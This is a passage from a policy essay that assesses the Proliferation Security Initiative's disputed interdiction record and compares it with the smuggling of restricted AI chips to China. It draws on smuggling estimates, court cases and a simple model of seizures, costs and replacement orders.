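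| Robert Joseph | 18 July 2006 | The PSI had "played a key role in helping to interdict more than 30 shipments" | Not given |

These figures can't be added. Rice's nine months ran from about September 2004 to May 2005, and Joseph's first figure starts in April 2005, so both may include cargo that governments stopped that spring. Joseph's second figure has no starting date and could be a running total that includes the other two, since 11 plus about 24, minus a few duplicates, is a little over 30. But then the PSI would have had almost no successes in its first fifteen months, when officials were already claiming some, including the BBC China.

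The three claims also use different units. A government that refuses an export licence prevents a transfer before any shipment sets out. One "occasion" could involve several crates on several ships, or a single phone call. Joseph's phrase "a key role in helping" is also a weaker claim than Rice's, which credited the PSI with the interdictions.

Nobody outside government can check the figures, because the officials gave no list of cases. Joseph said that cooperation under the PSI had stopped exports to Iran's missile programme and exports of equipment related to heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium. But a researcher would need to know who sold the goods, when, and which government stopped them to verify even those claims.

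Later writers have added little. In July 2011 Belcher called the PSI a success credited with "more than two dozen" interdictions, fewer than Joseph had claimed five years earlier. She may have been relying on his June 2006 speech. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 briefing cites no official total after July 2006.

By 2012 American officials had stopped counting in this way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked them why they did not track interdictions. According to GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), they replied that the PSI builds the capacity to interdict, but governments do not carry out interdictions as part of it. They also said they could not credit successful interdictions to PSI activities, partly because so many other efforts had the same aim.

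This is hard to reconcile with what Rice and Joseph had said. For the same events, the number of PSI interdictions is zero, and always will be, under the officials' 2012 definition, but more than 30 under Stephen Rademaker's, which credits the PSI whenever endorsing states stop a cargo together.

### What a count leaves out

Even a complete and honest count of stopped shipments would not tell us what the PSI achieved. We would need to compare two worlds, one with the PSI and one without it. Let T be the number of shipments that smugglers attempt and S the number that governments stop. T₁ and S₁ are the numbers with the PSI, and T₀ and S₀ are the numbers without it. The shipments that arrive are those attempted minus those stopped, so the number that the PSI kept from arriving is:

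(T₀ − S₀) − (T₁ − S₁) = (T₀ − T₁) + (S₁ − S₀)

The first term on the right is deterrence, the number of shipments that smugglers would have attempted without the PSI but didn't. The second is the number of extra shipments that governments stopped because of it. The official totals give at most S₁, and probably only part of it, since they cover cases in which PSI partners cooperated. They don't measure the other three quantities.

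Suppose that with the PSI in place, smugglers attempt 100 shipments and governments stop 30, so 70 arrive. If smugglers would also have attempted 100 without the PSI, and governments would have stopped 25, the PSI prevented five arrivals. If smugglers would have attempted 120 without it, and governments would still have stopped 25, it prevented 25. If there would have been 100 attempts and 30 stops without it, it prevented none. An official could truthfully report 30 interdictions in all three cases.

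The formula also accounts for replacements. If a buyer loses a crate of valves and successfully orders another, he adds one to both the shipments stopped and the shipments attempted, so the seizure has only delayed him. Delay can be valuable when inspectors or diplomats are catching up with a weapons programme, but a count treats the delay as a permanent loss and gives a crate of ordinary pumps the same weight as a crate of centrifuge rotors.

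A rise in the number of stopped shipments would not prove that the PSI was responsible either. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments might stop more shipments because smuggling has increased or because intelligence has improved. Officials made a similar point to GAO, adding that a rise could mean the PSI had failed to deter smugglers.

Some evidence suggests that governments would have stopped a fair number of shipments without the PSI. They were already cooperating to stop such cargo before 2003. The American procedure for deciding on an interdiction also predates the PSI. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) describes an eight-page presidential directive from 2002 that set out how American agencies should coordinate interdictions. When Congress asked for a directive on the PSI, the Bush administration replied that the existing one was enough. GAO disagreed, because the directive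 did not cover PSI meetings, exercises or outreach. But the administration's answer implies that the American procedure for stopping a particular shipment did not depend on the PSI.

Researchers could best narrow this uncertainty with a record of every suspect shipment that intelligence agencies have detected since several years before 2003, including those that got through. For each shipment, it would list when the agencies learned of it, when they asked another government for help, how long that government took to answer, what law it used, and whether anyone invoked the PSI. Researchers could then see whether governments answered faster or agreed more often after endorsing the Statement of Interdiction Principles. Because states endorsed it in different years, researchers could compare those that had with those that had not yet done so.

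That comparison would be seriously flawed, because governments tend to endorse the Statement when they have already decided to be more helpful. American officials told GAO that South Korea endorsed it as a result of taking part in PSI activities. But South Korea did so the day after North Korea's second nuclear test, which seems a more likely reason for the timing.

Measuring what got through is even harder, because smugglers don't report successful deliveries. Libya was an exception, because inspectors could compare what it had ordered with what had arrived. For North Korea, a UN panel of experts published detailed accounts of sanctions breaches, including many shipments that nobody had stopped, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. The PSI has never had anything similar. Belcher suggested that states report to one another on actions taken under the PSI, leaving out sensitive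 intelligence. She argued that secrecy need not prevent this, since states already had to report on how they enforced the UN resolutions on Iran and North Korea.

### What the auditors found

GAO spent six years asking American agencies to measure the PSI's results. Its first report, in September 2006, was classified, but GAO later said it had found that the agencies lacked policies to manage their PSI work and indicators of whether it was succeeding. GAO recommended that they fix this and develop a strategy for problems that kept recurring in interdictions. The agencies did not agree with either recommendation. In 2007 Congress wrote the recommendations into its "sense of Congress" provision.

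GAO's second report, in November 2008, found that no agency had established performance indicators. The State Department said it measured progress by the number of endorsing states, the number and complexity of exercises, and the number of boarding agreements. GAO objected that these depended heavily on other governments, so they were a poor measure of what the department's own work had achieved. The State Department also rejected a single written strategy, arguing that every interdiction was different. GAO answered that a strategy was needed because the same problems kept coming up. *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI*, an Arms Control Association article, interpreted the report as showing a dispute between the agencies and Congress over how to run the initiative.

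By March 2012, according to GAO's third report, the agencies had written down their policies but still had no systematic way to measure results. The FBI's goal for the PSI was to take part, including in at least one exercise a year. The FBI said it had formally evaluated a workshop it sponsored in Budapest in 2009, but it could not find the evaluation. The State Department missed its target of 100 endorsing states in the 2009 fiscal year and set no target for the next two. Customs and Border Protection had not updated its plan since June 2006.

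GAO proposed that the agencies link what they spent to what changed. They could record the cost of a training course on gaps in national law, count the officials who attended, test what they had learned, and later check whether their countries had passed stronger laws. The Pentagon partly agreed, but the State Department refused, arguing that the PSI is a voluntary association whose participants have very different abilities, and that it must not "grade" them.

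The State Department's objection was reasonable, because a public ranking might drive away the weaker states that the PSI most needs to help, but the department could have kept its assessments private. In its written reply, the department called the total number of endorsing states a key measure of the PSI's "relevance and health". Yet its own officials told GAO that this total ignores strategy, since winning over one important country may matter more than winning over several that are easier to persuade.

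The dispute ended when GAO marked its recommendations as implemented, after both departments said they were using a set of shared training tools and lessons, called Critical Capabilities and Practices, as their framework. The State Department's version contained no performance measures, but GAO had asked for them only "where possible" and accepted that the department had considered them. Congress had meanwhile abolished the annual PSI report in 2015, removing one of the few regular public sources of information.

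None of this shows that the PSI failed. GAO was auditing American agencies, and a programme can work without anyone measuring it. Even GAO's proposed framework would have tracked whether countries became better able to stop shipments rather than how many shipments arrived. The PSI was also cheap. The Pentagon, the only agency to report its costs consistently, reported spending about $519,000 on it in one year, not counting salaries, ship fuel and other operating costs. One important seizure every few years could justify American participation at that price, but the agencies could not show that the PSI had achieved this.

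### Three shipments from North Korea

Individual cases can show what a count omits, because we can ask what each government knew and which powers it used. Three shipments that left North Korea between 2002 and 2009 ended very differently.

The first was the missile cargo that a Pakistani military transport plane collected in the summer of 2002. The PSI did not yet exist, but it would have made little difference. Other states could not lawfully have searched the plane, and only a country on its route could have refused it passage. The plane could have flown home entirely over China, which has never endorsed the Statement. A similar flight today would deliver its missiles without appearing in any count of interdictions.

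The Kang Nam is a harder case because nobody boarded the ship, so people outside North Korea can't be sure what it carried. The North Korean freighter left port in June 2009, days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1874 in response to the North's second nuclear test. American officials suspected it was carrying arms to Myanmar, and the destroyer John S. McCain followed it down the Chinese coast. The freighter turned round at about the end of the month and went home.

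Intelligence identified the ship, and an American destroyer followed it, which required no one's permission. The resolution banned arms exports from North Korea and barred states from refuelling ships they had good reason to suspect. A small freighter on so long a voyage might well have needed fuel, and Singapore was an obvious place to get it. Singapore had endorsed the Statement, so its habits of cooperation with Washington may have made it more certain to refuse fuel. But the resolution bound Singapore regardless, and it also bound Myanmar, which had not endorsed the Statement.

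The PSI therefore probably added little to the pressure on the Kang Nam. The resolution, the destroyer and American diplomacy are enough to explain why it turned back, and largely explain why the MV Light did the same two years later. The Kang Nam's voyage also may not count as a stopped shipment, because North Korea kept any weapons on board and could try again by another route.

In December 2009 an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang landed in Bangkok to refuel. Thai officials, reportedly acting on American intelligence, searched it and found about 35 tonnes of arms, including rockets and rocket-propelled grenades. The paperwork described the cargo as oil-drilling equipment, and the flight documents reportedly indicated that the plane was bound for Iran. Thailand kept the weapons but later dropped the charges against the crew and deported them.

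Thailand's seizure of the plane was a clear success for interdiction, but Thailand did not endorse the Statement until 2012. It needed only a good tip, because the plane had landed there to refuel, Thai law covered weapons and false declarations, and a Security Council resolution required Thailand to seize North Korean arms. Much of the cargo was conventional weaponry, which is outside the PSI's scope.

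The Bangkok seizure shows that S₀, the number of shipments governments would stop without the PSI, is too large to ignore. But the resolution that gave Thailand a clear duty applied only to North Korea. If a suspect cargo is going from a European factory to a front company in the Gulf, there may be no resolution that names the buyer, and officials must decide quickly whether to hold goods that look harmless. The PSI could make more difference there, because officials would have a prior commitment and a known contact. Governments are also least likely to publish these cases.

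### The indirect effects

Supporters increasingly defend the PSI, as Rademaker did in 2005, by arguing that it has improved states' ability to act. They claim it has led to better laws, faster decisions, more practice, and higher costs for smugglers.

Belcher makes the most ambitious claim about law, arguing that the PSI influenced Resolution 1540, the 2005 SUA Protocol, the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and the Beijing Convention of 2010, which makes it a crime to transport illicit weapons material by civil aircraft. Parts of Resolution 1540 closely resemble the Statement. Officials told her that relationships formed through the PSI helped them negotiate the Beijing Convention, which came into force in 2018.

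All of these texts came after the PSI, but the PSI did not necessarily cause them. Belcher describes Resolution 1540 as a formal approach that the United States pursued at the same time as the informal one, so the wording may be similar because American officials worked on both. The sanctions resolutions have an even more obvious cause in North Korea's nuclear tests and Iran's enrichment of uranium. The officials' account of the Beijing Convention is more persuasive because it describes how the PSI helped, although they had an interest in saying so.

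National laws raise a similar problem. Endorsing states promise to review their laws, but since April 2004 Resolution 1540 has required every state to have effective controls. If a country passed an export control law in 2008, it may have been keeping its promise, obeying the Security Council, or responding to American aid and pressure. The chain GAO proposed from training courses to new laws would have helped, because a researcher could have asked the officials who drafted a law where they got the idea.

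There is a little more evidence that the PSI helps officials find one another. In 2011 Colombia's national police asked the FBI for PSI training that the bureau could not afford. GAO reports that the FBI used its PSI contacts to connect them with Spanish police, who had already scheduled a suitable course for Latin American countries. The example is minor, but it is one of the few documented cases in which the network had an identifiable effect. Similar contacts might save hours when a ship is about to leave port, which fits Tobey's view that the PSI made the BBC China easier to stop.

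In the early years, the network was much stronger among the states that needed it least. GAO counted 36 exercises between September 2003 and September 2008, and states outside the Operational Experts Group had hosted or co-hosted only six. When the FBI ran a workshop in 2006 on identifying WMD-related goods, it invited only the group's 19 other members at the time. More than 70 endorsing states therefore had much less contact with American officials. The US agencies accepted GAO's criticism and began to hold regional meetings. At an Australian event in September 2010, eight of the 17 delegations came from countries not normally invited to the main planning meetings.

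The exercises also focused on navies at first, although customs officers and police do most of the searching and seizing. The Pentagon found it easier to add a PSI scenario to an existing military exercise than to organise a separate one, but some countries' constitutions or politics keep soldiers out of law enforcement. In one case, the foreign participants refused to include the PSI in a military exercise, saying it belonged in a police exercise. According to American officials, the first live PSI exercise to focus mostly on law enforcement took place in New Zealand in September 2008, five years after the PSI began.

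Practice probably helps, because officials who have rehearsed a search are less likely to discover during a real one that nobody has the authority to store the cargo. The Pentagon used a game at the Naval War College in 2007 to examine what happens to goods and smugglers after a seizure, and a simulation in February 2008 to work through its boarding agreement with Malta. But no one seems to have checked whether countries that took part in exercises later handled real cases better. Reports on individual events recorded participants' comments and ideas for the next event, but GAO found that the reports did not connect these with the PSI's purpose.

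The claim about higher costs is the most important, because deterrence could matter more than all the seizures together, but it is also the hardest to test. The National Institute Press study reports that smugglers had turned to air freight and valid flags, which suggests that they noticed the PSI, and detours cost money. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare what weapons programmes paid for controlled goods with the ordinary market price, both before and after 2003. A growing mark-up would suggest that supply had become riskier. But export controls, sanctions and better intelligence would raise the mark-up too, and North Korea and Iran have shown that they will pay a great deal.

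The PSI has probably helped stop or delay some shipments that would otherwise have arrived, mainly by making friendly governments quicker and better prepared. Unless it also deterred many shipments, the number is probably well below the official totals, because the United States and its allies would have stopped many of the same cargoes anyway. No public evidence supports a more precise estimate.

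### The routes that remain open

The PSI's coverage has improved a good deal since the BBC China sailed. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Libya and the ship's apparent flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, had not endorsed the Statement in 2003, but all four have since done so. If officials detected the same shipment today, they could ask an endorsing government for help at almost every stage.

Egypt, which controls the Suez Canal, is an exception. In 2011 Belcher listed it among the important absentees and warned that smugglers could exploit the gaps. The gaps are a greater weakness than the number of absentees suggests, because a smuggler needs only one open route, and new endorsements do little if cargo can avoid those states.

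China matters most because goods can originate there, change ships there, and fly over its territory. The cargo that American forces seized off Sri Lanka in November 2025, for example, came from China.

Although China is outside the PSI, it must obey Security Council resolutions and has its own export controls. Beijing could also quietly stop a shipment at American request without endorsing the PSI, much as Taiwan has helped from outside. But the PSI cannot make Beijing willing to act. In 2007 Congress asked the administration to encourage Russia and China to participate, but neither does today.

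The PSI's effect therefore probably varies greatly by route. It should be greatest for specialised equipment made in Europe, Japan or South Korea, or passing through Singapore or the Gulf, where endorsing states control the factories and ports. It should be smallest for trade among China, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran. If smugglers have shifted from the first kind of route to the second, governments could stop a growing share of the shipments they can reach while about as many shipments arrive as before.

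### The PSI now

Endorsing states still train together, as they did in Japan and France in December 2025, but they now say less about what they have stopped. By 2018, the Congressional Research Service had noted that the need to credit operations to the PSI seemed to have receded, and that recent meetings were concentrating on skills, good practice and cooperation between agencies. The subjects had also broadened, with the 2016 meeting discussing proliferation finance and "intangible" transfers of know-how or designs, which involve no goods for customs officers to find.

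PSI participants have also used joint statements to support sanctions. In May 2018 they called on states to enforce two new Security Council resolutions on North Korea, and in October 2026 they issued a joint statement on Iran. Such statements can put pressure on governments that trade with the target and make it more awkward for signatories to ignore suspect cargo entering their own ports, but they are not evidence that anyone has stopped a shipment.

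Iran would now be a poor test of the PSI. Since the American blockade began in 2026, warships have been turning back vessels that no endorsing state would have stopped in peacetime. If fewer missile parts reach Iran this year, the blockade will be a more likely reason than the PSI.

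## How restricted AI chips travel, and how they differ from centrifuge parts

The PSI targets goods that few governments want and almost none admit to buying. Companies, by contrast, sell AI accelerators openly and in huge numbers, and the United States objects only to some of the buyers. Much of the smuggling therefore begins as an ordinary sale, and the crime often happens after the chips have reached a lawful destination.

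### From chip to data centre

Nvidia, the American company that designed most of the chips in the smuggling cases, sells some accelerators as plug-in cards weighing a little over a kilogram. Others travel inside a server, a metal case that typically holds eight accelerators plus ordinary processors, memory, fans and network ports. Data centres stack servers in refrigerator-sized cabinets called racks, and connect the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model. Some recent designs come as a complete rack of 72 accelerators.

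A chip can have several lawful owners before anyone uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and others go through a handful of large distributors, who sell to many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller plans to divert them, though they may not ignore warning signs.

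Invoices are a poor guide to where chips go. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said the vast majority of advanced chips booked as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. Singapore's customs officers cannot search a crate shipped directly between two other countries, even if a Singaporean company is paying for it.

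The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. They generally require a licence to send the more powerful accelerators, or servers containing them, to China (including Hong Kong) and Macau, or to companies headquartered there. In the court cases, Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 all count as restricted. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, but Washington restricted that too in April 2025, then relented in July.

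A Chinese company that buys a smuggled H100 generally breaks no Chinese law, and some buyers don't hide the purchase. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Libya, by contrast, had to hide its centrifuges from inspectors even after they arrived.

### How much gets through

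The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

An H100-equivalent measures computing power, not the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's. An old A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as more than two. Epoch's median corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

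Epoch made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted from the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found about 25% of all diversion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This guess affects the result more than any other, because each chip found represents four diverted chips at 25% and ten at 10%. Epoch based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

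Epoch's other calculation starts from the grey market inside China. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion calculation. Epoch then averaged random draws from the two results, giving more weight to diversion.

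Epoch's combined range is probably a little too narrow. Averaging the two estimates reduces uncertainty this much only if their errors are independent, but several of the same traders appear in both sets of evidence. The diversion estimate also depends heavily on two companies, the customer in the Super Micro case and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which together account for almost 90% of the alleged total.

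The evidence on Megaspeed is the weaker of the two. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though they are not necessarily in China. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

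Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

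The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller moves, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Customs statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips at the prices in the Super Micro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap may not all be smuggling. But we would expect this pattern if smugglers lied to customs officers when leaving Malaysia and had no reason to lie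 when entering China.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had orders placed by a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call only "Company-1". That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

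Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them there in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors give a figure for only one short period, alleging that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They say that most of the rest of the $2.5 billion worth of servers Company-1 bought was diverted too. The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement whether the servers went by air or sea.

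Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough room for everything it was buying. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers were already in China.

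The conspirators staged some of the same dummies again in December 2025, this time for an inspector from the US Commerce Department. The evening before, a camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

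The announcement does not explain what first led investigators to the scheme. The known warning signs were a customer buying more than it could use and paperwork that didn't match its buildings. A naval officer or customs inspector looking at a single shipment would not have seen either.

Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so no court has yet tested the case against either man. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, whose chief executive says the men deceived the company.

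### Fake labels in Texas and forklifts in Taiwan

In another case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice said that between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and the chips went to China, Hong Kong and other restricted places, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

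Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. The men allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, Mondaq reports. Workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers misdescribed the goods and their destination. Published accounts give less detail about how the goods were transported.

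Epoch counts only 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China, based on Hsu's plea deal. In another case in Epoch's table, H100s cost about $25,000 each, and at that price $160 million would buy 6,400. If Hao Global's chips cost about the same, most of the $160 million worth never reached China, or at least Hsu did not admit that they did.

The best evidence about transport comes from Taiwan. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city, charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a more recent chip. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. The alleged smugglers moved the servers with forklifts and shipping containers, according to a New York Times report cited in GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. That suggests a sea route and counts against an earlier claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, that such machines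 are too big to smuggle.

By late 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. One of these, in Los Angeles, shows especially well why interdiction is difficult. The shipments had labels for Malaysia or Singapore, and exporters did not need a licence to send chips to either country at the time. An officer who opened the crates at the dock would have found goods that matched the paperwork and could legally go to the country on the label.

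### The same test applied to both cargoes

The centrifuge parts on the BBC China also looked like ordinary goods and passed through a front company, but the two trades have less in common beyond that.

| | Centrifuge parts for Libya | AI accelerators for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | About a million parts for 10,000 machines | About 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, on Epoch's median |
| Value | Perhaps $11 per kilogram of aluminium, at the factory's price | About $1,900 per kilogram of server |
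| Civilian market | None for the finished machine outside a few enrichment companies | Data centres almost everywhere |
| What an inspector sees | Metal parts that even experts could not identify for certain | A branded product with a serial number |
| Substitutes | Almost none for the rotor | Other Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, rented computing |

The values per kilogram are rough. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, had a contract worth $3.4 million and bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which gives $11 a kilogram if all of the metal went into the parts. Machining surely wasted a good deal of it, but even if nine-tenths became scrap, the figure would be only $113. Khan's customers paid far more than SCOPE charged. For the servers, Epoch counts about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, or $31,000 a chip and $250,000 for a server of eight. The Taiwanese servers were worth more than twice that.

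Air freight adds little to the cost of a $250,000 server, but it isn't worth paying for to save a fortnight on a few hundred dollars' worth of aluminium castings. Boarding at sea, which the PSI spent so much effort on, is therefore less relevant to chips. Their high value also makes small shipments profitable to smuggle. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in all, or about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server.

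It takes an expert to recognise a centrifuge casing, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own a few thousand of them. An Nvidia server is easy to recognise unless someone has changed the label, but lawful buyers take so many that finding one isn't evidence of smuggling. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those were equivalent to 2 million H100s, about three times Epoch's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled to China in two years.

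China also has substitutes, though they are worse. Before H20 chips were restricted, it legally imported enough of them to equal about 220,000 H100s. Huawei makes its own accelerators, but Epoch estimates that one of Huawei's large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. A Chinese company that loses a shipment can still train a model on the chips it has, but training will take longer or the model will be smaller.

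### Ten thousand accelerators as cargo

Ten thousand accelerators would make a serious, though no longer exceptional, AI data centre. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, its own eight-chip server, gives a weight of about 130 kg, or 170 kg packed for shipping. The load is then:

10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers

1,250 × 170 kg ≈ 213 tonnes

A Boeing 777 freighter carries about 102 tonnes, so by weight all the data centre's servers would fill two planes and put a few tonnes on a third. Packed servers are bulky, and a plane may run out of room before it reaches its weight limit, so three or four flights is a safer guess. By sea, the servers would fill at least eight 40-foot containers, and probably more because of their bulk, compared with five for the BBC China's illicit cargo.

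The 72-chip racks have about the same total weight. Each weighs around 1.36 tonnes, so the 139 needed for ten thousand chips would weigh about 190 tonnes before packing. (GZERO's description of servers with a handful of chips weighing "several thousand pounds" fits a rack better than a single server.) Ten thousand plug-in cards would weigh about twelve tonnes without packaging and take up part of one plane, and the buyer could put them into servers bought in China.

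If the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's figure all travelled in eight-chip servers, they weighed about 9,900 tonnes, enough to fill 97 cargo planes, or roughly one a week for two years. Even that much cargo could be missed, because Hong Kong's airport alone handles more than four million tonnes a year and the smugglers didn't use planes that could be identified as theirs. At these prices and weights, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would have weighed about 350 tonnes, moved in about three weeks.

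### Replacing what is lost

Suppose that a buyer needs N chips and that governments catch a share p of whatever he orders. If he orders X, then (1 − p)X arrive. To receive N, he must order:

X = N / (1 − p)

| Share caught | Order needed to receive 10,000 | Cost of the lost chips at $31,250 each |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10% | 11,111 | $35 million |
| 25% | 13,333 | $104 million |
| 50% | 20,000 | $313 million |
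| 90% | 100,000 | $2.8 billion |

Intercepting a quarter of the chips, which would be a remarkable achievement, raises the buyer's bill for the same number of chips by a third. Until the share intercepted gets very high, interception works like a tax, adding to the buyer's costs without cutting off the supply.

Buyers in China already seem to pay that much. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who loses a share p of his chips and sells the rest at m times what he paid breaks even when (1 − p)m = 1, or p = 1 − 1/m. At a mark-up of 1.5 this is a third of his chips, and at 2 it is half. He also pays for bribes and freight and risks prison, so his real margin is thinner, but an occasional seizure wouldn't put him out of business.

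Epoch's 25% detection rate covers diversion that was eventually discovered, usually long after the chips had arrived, so it is not an estimate of p. Epoch also left known failed attempts out of its database. Catching one repeat offender can reveal years of past shipments without stopping any of them. The share intercepted on the way is probably much lower than 25%.

A centrifuge plant, by contrast, needs every type of part. The scarcest part limits the number of machines a programme can build, so Libya's casings were useless without rotors. If a plant needed ten special parts, each from a single supplier, and governments had a 25% chance of stopping each one for good, the chance that all ten would arrive would be 0.75^10, or under 6%. A chip buyer facing the same 25% would receive three-quarters of the chips and could start work.

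This contrast holds only if the part is irreplaceable. Libya could have ordered more casings, and then the formula for chips would have applied to them too. Rotors were harder to replace, because few workshops in the world could make them and most of those worked under government control.

The model also makes smuggling look easier than it is. It assumes that smugglers can always buy more chips. If demand for a new chip exceeds supply, or if suppliers have become wary, a buyer may be unable to order a third more and cannot replace the chips that are seized. The model also treats p as fixed, even though a bigger order may attract more attention. One broker in Epoch's table arranged a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia (the chips apparently still got through).

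In the model, each seizure is also an isolated loss, whereas a good investigation shuts down a whole supplier. Two companies account for nearly 90% of alleged diversion, so closing one of them could reduce smuggling more than years of port searches. This was also true of Khan's network, and it may be the best argument for interdicting chips, because what investigators learn about the seller from a seized crate's paperwork matters more than the crate itself.

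Delay also matters, because a replacement order that takes six months to arrive brings chips that are six months closer to being outdated. Accelerators are not perfectly interchangeable, either. A large training run works best on thousands of identical chips connected by special switches and cables, and a buyer who has the servers but not the switches has a problem a little like Libya's. Smuggled batches of mixed chip types would suit many small users better than one big laboratory. It is hard to say how much this slows Chinese developers, because they don't publish where their chips came from.

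### Computing without cargo

A company in China can also use restricted chips that never leave Malaysia. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the story. Companies can also send the data over the internet instead of flying it in.

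Cargo searches can do little to stop AI models from crossing borders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Centrifuge designs can cross borders just as easily, but their owner still has to build the centrifuge. A finished AI model is ready to use, though running it for many users also requires chips.

For years, American controls restricted the sale of this hardware but let Chinese companies rent it abroad, with some limits on which companies could rent it and what they could use it for. Epoch left these rentals out of its smuggling estimate because they were mostly legal, so the estimate understates how much restricted computing power Chinese companies could use.

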